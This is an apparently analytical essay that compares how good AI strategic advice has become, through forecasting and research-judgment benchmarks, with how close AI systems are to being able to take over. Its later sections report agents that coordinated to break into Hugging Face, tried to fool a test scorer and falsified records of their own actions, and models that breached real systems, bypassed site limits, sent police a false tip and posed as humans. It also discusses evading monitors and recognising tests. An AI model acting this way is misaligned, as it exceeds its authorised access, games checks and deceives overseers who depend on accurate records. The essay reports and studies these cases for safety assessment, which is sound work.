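On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough starts a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Governments and companies then have to deal with extremely advanced and possibly hostile systems using much the same institutions as today. This leaves little or no time to get useful strategic advice from AI, because systems go from being of limited use to being very dangerous before anybody has learnt to work with them.

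On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems carry out larger and larger tasks across many industries before the explosion begins. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, which would make advice easier to use. But by then many people may have lost their jobs, and governments may be struggling to keep up. Businesses would also have given AI systems a good deal of money and access, which could lower T.

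On the "epistemics first" path, AI systems become part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. People who use the right systems understand their situation better than anybody can today, and large-scale agreements may become possible before more dangerous systems arrive. This is the most favourable order for advice. Forethought warns that the same systems could mislead or manipulate the people who rely on them.

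*Cyborg Periods* had already framed the question as which field AI automates first. If AI automates coordination before AI research, people could agree on limits while they still hold most of the power. If it automates AI research first, they may have to negotiate those limits with old methods while AI systems change rapidly. The post says existential risk would be lower if coordination stayed ahead of the automation of power, or if alignment research stayed ahead of AI research. It says people probably can't predict the actual path, so it emphasizes getting good at correcting course.

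Forethought gives two main reasons to doubt the silent path. First, technological progress rarely makes large jumps, so systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones should change a good deal before the dangerous ones arrive. Second, present systems seem close to the kinds that could have that effect. These are sensible reasons to expect some useful advice before takeover, but they are weaker evidence of how long the useful period will last, since steady progress can still be fast.

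Forethought also thinks that people can alter the order by investing in some technologies and slowing the adoption of others. To predict the order, it suggests looking at factors such as what each change requires technically, who has an incentive to push for it, and how long people would take to adopt it. By these criteria, strategic advice has middling prospects of arriving early, because companies are building much of the general reasoning ability it requires but have less incentive to develop the parts that are hard to score.

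Adopting AI advice may be the slowest part, since a government that could get excellent advice might still take years to change how it makes decisions. An AI system attempting a takeover would not have to wait for that change, because it could use whatever access companies had already given it for other purposes.

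## How to measure whether AI advice is good enough to use

A company might ask an AI system whether to wait six months before training the system's successor. The answer is good enough to use if the company makes a better decision with it than with the help it already has, such as its own staff, hired experts or a prediction market. For most strategic decisions, nobody can make that comparison directly, so researchers test separate skills that go into advice. The results get harder to interpret as the tasks come closer to real decisions. Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to test.

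### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

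Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating under this rule. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores a worse 0.25. On average, stating the wrong probability worsens the score by the square of the error, here 0.2² = 0.04. Over a few questions, luck can easily outweigh a difference of that size.

For example, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares prediction market prices for the November 2026 US Senate elections with the forecasts of superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Across 16 races, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better. These averages assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. The superforecasters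 and the market favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market 43%. The Democrat won, so the superforecasters scored 0.23 on that race and the market 0.32. If the Democrat had lost, the gap between the two averages would have been about 0.004 instead of 0.015.

A company that bases one large decision on one forecast has even less evidence, because it can learn almost nothing about the quality of its adviser from a single outcome. It has to rely on the adviser's record on other questions, which may differ from the one it faces.

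### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the main public benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains the difference between its two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from templates, using regular data series such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market questions" come from platforms where people bet on or predict events. These questions more often require judgment about events without close precedents, so they are more like the ones a strategist faces.

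In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A forecaster whose every probability misses the true chance by 13 percentage points scores about 0.017 worse than one who is exactly right. The superforecasters and the newest models had answered none of the same questions, so the scores are adjusted for difficulty.

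Bastani and colleagues estimated that the gap equaled about a year of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, four months sooner than its central estimate. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results.

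"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results do not rule out a modest difference in either direction, and the institute describes them as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

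#### An old baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the baseline.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the date is not the only problem. The superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, but they worked largely alone and hardly updated. The article cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. It also suggests that market questions may need less judgment than the institute believes. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach with climate data.

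Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. The argument about teamwork is still good, because a government that pays for human forecasts would presumably pay for a team. Good Judgment adds that AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but concedes that the sample is small.

Some of the people who think AI has caught up have commercial ties too. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now considers them close, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he discloses working with an AI forecasting company. The founder of another such company told the blogger Scott Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting exchange in seven months. Alexander believed the claim,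 but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

#### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price along with each market question, so a system could do well by repeating the price. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In the January version of Cassi's system, a language model reviewed any forecast that differed greatly from the market price and could change it. This step improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap between AI and superforecasters at the time.

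*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price as their forecast. The table uses ForecastBench's index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
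| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so it is reasonable to judge them without the correction, and without it both did significantly better than the price.

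The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying them does not give AI an unfair advantage. But because forecasters can copy the price, the market questions mostly measure whether they can improve on a crowd's existing estimate. A company wondering how a rival would react to a private offer has no such estimate. Without the price, the baseline models did barely better than someone who always says 50%. Those models also lacked the search tools of the best entries, so this result probably understates what AI can do, but the best entries' scores with the price are weak evidence of how well they would do without it.

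The *Financial Times* ran a test closer to this problem, on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. As Good Judgment describes it, an AI system did only as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. A week before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but that is weak evidence of better judgment, since anyone who is sure of a likely event will usually be right.

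### Tests with new human forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament series that avoids the problem of an old baseline. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same new questions as the AI systems. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the systems cannot copy them, though systems that search the web could still find market prices. Typical questions from spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

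Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best AI systems into one team and those of the Pros into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The AI team lost clearly in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, a difference that is far from statistically significant.

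These results are stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because the people and the machines were forecasting at the same time. The Pros won every Metaculus season, but their margins in 2026 were small, which answers Good Judgment's argument that they had won every season "by a large margin".

In the summer season, four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system. Teams of AI systems do better than single ones, but bigger teams are not always better. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so an overseer who wants a second opinion should consult a few systems with good records instead of as many as possible.

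### What forecasting scores leave out

Companies and governments can now get AI forecasts of ordinary public events that are about as good as those of excellent human forecasters, and get them faster and more cheaply. These forecasts are useful to an overseer who wants to know whether a law will pass or when a chip factory will open. But a recommendation depends on what would happen under each of several choices.

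According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Institute staff told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person, but were working on a benchmark to find out.

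Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to choose. Suppose a company's rival is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. A cautious rival will wait with 80% probability and a reckless one with 20%, whatever the company does. The company can partly tell which kind of rival it has, so it waits 90% of the time if the rival is cautious and 10% of the time if the rival is reckless. An outside forecaster would correctly say that the rival has a 74% chance of waiting if the company waits and a 26% chance if it doesn't. The company might conclude that waiting will persuade its rival to wait, even though its choice has no effect on the rival.

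One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for cautious and reckless rivals, which would reveal that the company's choice makes no difference. Real decisions involve many such factors, and just ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations. People could not forecast the outcome for every combination, but an AI system could at modest cost. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works.

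The institute plans to measure this ability with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This shows what the decision caused, which historical records can't show. The game is much simpler than the real world, so a good score would not show that an AI system could predict the effects of a real policy. The test could still show how much less accurate a system is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

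According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so this case alone proves little, but a long run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence of bias. Some experts deny that there is a general bias. If there is, overseers should trust AI forecasts less on the speed of AI progress, which they most need to know, than on elections or interest rates.

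Average accuracy also doesn't reflect which errors matter. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to prevent a $20 million loss, which is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 5%. An adviser who says 30% when the true chance is 40% does no harm, because the company buys the precaution anyway. An adviser who says 4% when the true chance is 8% leads the company to skip a precaution it should buy. Yet the harmless error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, and the harmful one by only 0.0016. Many of the dangers that overseers worry about are unlikely in any one year, so a system could have an excellent average score and still be unreliable about them.

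Some advice can't be scored for a long time. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried an AI forecaster on a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, but nobody can score it until 2040.

### Judging proposals for safety research

An adviser on safety also has to say which work should get people and computing power. We can seldom check this advice against results, because nobody carries out all the rejected proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the judgment of experienced researchers as the standard, and tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals the researchers preferred.

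The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote questions that might have prompted each proposal, and the team added others and kept 45 in total. The model then generated 135 new proposals from these questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of the researchers read the proposals, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussing them.

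Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers shared that preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

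On these pairs, human researchers agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. The models' figures are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance and the order of the other models means little. The human figure is similarly uncertain because it rests on 85 pairs. A stricter estimate of human agreement, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, is 83%.

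Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, according to Baig and colleagues. Overseers therefore can't assume that a model with a high score on ordinary agent tasks has this kind of judgment.

#### Why the models did badly

Part of the gap arises because models tended to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score under the same conditions was 60%, so it must have agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

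This makes the result somewhat less discouraging, because a better prompt might fix that fault. But even on pairs from different questions, Fable 5 still scored below the researchers, who agreed on 79% of such pairs before the limit on repeated proposals was applied. An overseer who asks a model to choose between plans might also run into the same problem without noticing, since the model could favour the plan that best fits the wording of the request over the one that would do the most good.

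Changing the order in which the two proposals were presented moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Overseers can easily check for this by asking twice, with the options reversed the second time. If the recommendation changes, they know without waiting for the outcome that the model does not consistently favor either option.

Both the researchers and the models worked quickly. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it. The models typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) and could not discuss their answers with anyone. More time might well help Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but other models did not consistently gain from extra effort. An AI company choosing its next large safety project would spend far more than ten minutes on each option,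 and TASTE doesn't measure how well researchers or models would do with days of work and access to the literature.

#### What agreement with experts can show

A model that predicts expert preferences could save researchers a lot of time by sorting hundreds of proposals and leaving only the best for people to read. A target of 77% is sensible for that use.

Agreement with the researchers is a poor target for a model that is supposed to improve on their judgment. If they share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work, a model that avoids the mistake loses points. Differing expectations about such matters caused 23% of the disagreements the team analysed, more than any other cause. Misreading caused 17%, and discussion could correct that much more easily.

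Training on expert preferences might also teach the wrong thing. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' choices, the models often tried to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A company that trained an adviser on its directors' past decisions could get a system that predicts what they want to hear.

The pairs in TASTE are also those where one researcher was confident and saw a large difference. Strategic choices that reach the head of a company tend to be close, since someone lower down has usually settled the rest. The initial 53% agreement is probably a better guide to how well experts would agree on such choices. So the human advice an AI adviser has to compete with may not be very reliable either.

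### Research with measurable results

AI does much better at choosing experiments when it can measure the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI development. The model being tested chose an experiment, a separate AI system wrote the code and reported what happened, and the model then planned the next experiment. Using the same coding system for every model separates skill at designing experiments from skill at programming.

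Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, measuring how much computing each needed to reach the same result. The experts needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

Being able to measure results probably helps explain why AI showed better research judgment than people in *TasteVal* and worse judgment in TASTE, but the tests also differ in other ways. In *TasteVal*, somebody had already chosen the problem, and the model could learn from its failures over many hours. In TASTE, it had to compare whole projects without running anything. A company deciding whether to delay a successor can run some experiments first, such as trials of its safety tests on existing models. *TasteVal* is the better guide for that part of the decision, while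 TASTE is closer to deciding which experiments would matter and what to do if their results conflict.

The speed of improvement is also uncertain. The best models' scores for computing saved had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their scores for final results on the same problems doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The measures probably differ because extra computing brings diminishing gains, so a slightly better result can equal a large saving in computing. Forecasts of when AI advice will be good enough that rely on these trends therefore depend on which measure matters for advice.

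Other experiments fit the same pattern. The Anthropic agents that reduced ten alignment failures had a metric to score their work, and they found methods that beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In July 2026, another team reported giving agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. These agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The failures recurred in a repeat with a different model and different software.

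*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability. An organisation should therefore try a model on some of its staff advisers' work, rather than assume that the model with the best overall score can do it.

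### What a better test would contain

The tests so far measure useful parts of advice, but none measures whether people make better strategic decisions when they consult an AI system. Measuring that would require two groups of overseers facing the same kinds of decision, one with the AI adviser and one with the best other help available. The test would score the overseers' decisions as well as the advice, because good advice doesn't help if nobody acts on it.

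The questions should come from people with real decisions to make. Good Judgment proposes a competition that would take questions from public and private decision-makers, cover different time horizons, have regular updates, and publish every forecast. Some questions for testing advice on AI would have to be confidential. A company's question about its own safety tests, for example, is useful partly because outsiders have never seen the answer, and publishing it might help an attacker.

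Dominus argues that any test which supplies a strong starting point should report the score for merely repeating it. In a test of advice, the starting point is what the organisation's own people already think. If a company's staff favour waiting and the AI adviser agrees, the adviser may have added nothing, even if waiting turns out well. The test's organisers should therefore record the staff's view before anyone consults the AI and credit the adviser only for improving on it, so that an AI that flatters the staff by agreeing with them scores close to zero.

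The hardest part is learning how rejected options would have turned out. When options look about equally good, an organisation could choose between them by lot. Suppose an AI company has 40 small safety projects and enough computing power for 20. It could ask the AI adviser to rank them all, then run the clear favourites and draw lots among the rest. If the ranking is informative, the projects ranked higher should do better on average among those that are run. Choosing the close cases by chance also avoids the mistake in the example of the cautious rival, where the choice and the outcome had a common cause. A company can't draw lots over whether to pause, but testing the adviser on small projects would test some of the same judgment.

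Past decisions could supply more test cases. The organisers would give an AI system the papers that a ministry or company had when it made a decision, and ask for a recommendation and a forecast for each option. The model's training data may include the outcome, however. The *Financial Times* guarded against this by checking when each model's training data stopped. Confidential decisions that nobody ever wrote about would be safer still. Because we can only see what followed from the option people chose, these cases would test the forecasts better than the recommendation.

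Any such test would need about 190 independent decisions to distinguish, by the usual standards of statistical evidence, an adviser that picks the better of two options 60% of the time from one that guesses. A company that faces five major strategic choices a year would take almost 40 years to make that many, and its adviser would be obsolete within months. Several organisations could pool their results, or a company could test its adviser on the hundreds of smaller choices it makes each year about projects, staff and computing power. It would then have a record to consult when the adviser recommends waiting six months, though it would have to assume that judgment about small choices carries over to large ones.

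## How to tell how close AI systems are to being able to take over

Assessors separately test the skills that an AI system would need to take over, such as hacking, concealment and work on long projects, because they cannot safely let it attempt a real takeover. They could instead build a mock company and see whether the system seizes control of it, but a plan that beats mock defences might fail against real ones, and a system that recognised the test might behave differently. Even with results for each skill, assessors have to argue about whether any one system combines enough of them to beat the defences that people actually have.

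Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, takes this approach. The skills it covers include opaque reasoning (thinking that leaves no readable record), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. The revised version also sets out specific pathways to harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or continuing to run inside the company without permission. For each pathway, an assessor can ask which skills the model would need and which defences would stop it.

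In such tests, success is better evidence than failure. A system that breaks into a well-protected computer has shown it can, but one that fails may still have the skill. The testers may have failed to draw it out, or the system may have failed on purpose. Unplanned incidents, of which there were several in 2026, are useful because they show what systems do without being asked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

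In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a test program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. At OpenAI's invitation, researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated what the agents had done.

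Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents that began this were mostly looking for a way to cheat, because mistakes in the benchmark had made their tasks impossible. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). They were reluctant to rely on it because they had concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included that check. Hundreds of agents spent the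 next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, and stealing answers was a lesser motive.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. While active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and nine of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had at some point taken on work that originated with it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job or calling a halt. Some agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that the others would learn something. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

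Bostrom had suggested that copies of an AI system might cooperate without the rivalries and leaks that spoil human conspiracies. This incident supports his suggestion, though the agents faced a common obstacle and few of them had a reason to defect. Not all of them cooperated. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed to one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another agent helped start the attack but vetoed a plan to manipulate people.

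Nobody had told the agents to contact one another or to attack an outside company. They had been told to hack something, which probably made hacking a more obvious way out of an impossible task. The incident is therefore good evidence that present systems can coordinate and break into real computers without being told to. As far as the investigators could tell, nearly all of the effort went toward scoring well on a test, so the incident is not evidence of a long-range plan to gain power.

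The agents also rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent attached a misleading description to a malicious software change. The incident therefore doesn't show how well such agents could hide if they tried. But these agents escaped notice without much effort. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was going on.

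The AI systems worked hard to fool the scorer, including by falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators saw were all small trials that a reader could easily spot, but people investigating an incident would rely on the same records.

#### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates and questions that the investigators could examine, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators could not query the unreleased model that produced most of the activity. They also had to use AI to read the transcripts. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced about 5% of the activity. In one case, an AI reader did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive.

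Some commenters on LessWrong argued against calling such an inquiry independent. One pointed out that the method would fail completely if AI systems were conspiring, because the system reading the evidence could be involved. Others noted that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first data proved inadequate. The investigators say that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

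These limits matter little for the scale of the attack, which the message board itself records, but they matter more for the conclusion that the agents had no larger aim. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation's scope.

### Other unauthorised actions

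Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they may have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about the models' aims, but they show that hacking skills measured in tests work on real systems. Axios took both companies' incidents to suggest that the models were trying to finish their assigned tests and had no independent goals.

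Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no other case of similar or greater severity.

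In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, which it judged less severe. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) lists some of them. Claude models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions to access public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

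A false tip to the police is far from a takeover, but these incidents are relevant because the models often worked around a restriction when they should have stopped, and people sometimes found out much later. For example, Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins. Long plans are much more likely to succeed if failures go unnoticed, as in the earlier ten-step example.

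*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes other agents that invented human identities and used them to manipulate people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki to work together on tasks, and some posed as its administrator. Moody objects to calling any of this "rogue" behaviour, because the word attributes human motives to software and obscures other issues. This is a reasonable objection to inferring from these incidents that the agents want power, but a weaker one to using the incidents as evidence of what the agents can do.

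### Hacking and long projects

Planned tests show how fast AI models have improved at hacking. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, rates it Critical in cybersecurity under the company's framework for classifying dangerous capabilities. Without the usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

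Expert testers found that Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers. But in separate tests by the security firm Irregular, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. The Critical rating covers one skill, which human criminals could also use, and it does not mean OpenAI believes Astra could take over.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra's score could mean that training has taught it to respect limits, or only that it has learned to recognise such tests. In tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. But according to OpenAI, Astra still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs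 for complex tasks. Planning a takeover would presumably be such a task, so this limit is important for as long as it lasts.

Progress on long projects has been as rapid. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In tests before its release, Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and helped to design three working electronic devices.

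These projects come with a clear brief, and nobody is trying to stop the agent from finishing them. Even so, a long plan would be fairly likely to fail at this success rate. If a plan depended on three such projects, each with an independent 41.3% chance of success, it would work about 7% of the time. If the agent could retry each project once without being noticed, that would rise to about 28%. At the 2025 success rate of 2.5%, the plan would almost never have worked, even with the retries.

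The best results come from different systems, so it would be a mistake to add them up as if they belonged to one. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra has the Critical rating for hacking, but scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 holds the record on that index, and Anthropic releases it with safeguards against hacking. However, the same underlying model is available to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic released the previous versions of Fable and Mythos, it described their overall hacking ability as the strongest of any model it had released. So one model probably already combines skill at hacking with skill at long projects. None of these scores measures whether many copies of it could also work together in secret against a well-defended company.

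### What developers and outside assessors conclude

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to an official answer. It assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, including a takeover. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The company judged the risk to be "low". It raised its estimate from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026).

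The risk of catastrophe can be low even if AI models are able to cause one, because the risk also depends on what the models are inclined to do. Some of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument concern those inclinations. One is that severe misalignment across all kinds of situations, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Another of the eight is that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist. The second claim is more relevant to judging how close systems are to being able to take over, because it assumes a system that might try. It is also one of the least confident claims in the report.

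Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without being caught. Anthropic has not seen its models plotting against it, but this is evidence against plotting only if the models would be bad at hiding it. The company acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

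Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, that it would probably make several attempts, and that monitors would probably catch at least one. This is the earlier argument about plans with many steps, and it depends on somebody noticing failures. The January break-in, which nobody discovered until August, weakens the argument somewhat, but it happened in an outside partner's test, which may be monitored differently from the company's own daily work.

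Outside assessors broadly agree, with reservations, that the risk has been low. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded from work inside Anthropic that models at the time would find it very hard to defeat the company's monitoring, largely because monitors could also catch them planning to. That protection will weaken if later models can plan more without writing their reasoning down.

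In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If they had, progress towards more dangerous systems may already be speeding up, and a judgment about July's models could go out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic considered its newest model still well below its human researchers and engineers.

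These reviews differ in how much the reviewers could check. METR had extensive non-public data for the review of automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it redacted nothing. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps in the company's argument but not incidents the company missed.

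### Which competence is ahead

A takeover would use hacking and coordination among copies of an AI, skills that an adviser hardly needs. Both now look more advanced than AI judgment about safety research, where the best model on TASTE did only slightly better than chance. If a takeover depended mainly on hacking and coordination, it would be alarming that these skills are developing ahead of judgment.

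However, a takeover may need judgment too. Suppose AI agents gained control of a company's computers. To keep control, they would have to predict how the staff, the government and rival companies would respond, and decide how long to stay hidden. They would also have to keep their successors loyal, as Carlsmith pointed out. TASTE suggests that agents are bad at choosing between research plans, and agents with such poor judgment might well lose control to their successors.

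Choosing between research proposals is only a small part of strategic judgment. AI systems already forecast public events about as well as excellent human forecasters, and a system could use the same skill to estimate when overseers will notice something. AI systems' judgment about rivals, loyalties and timing might be better or worse than their performance on either task suggests.

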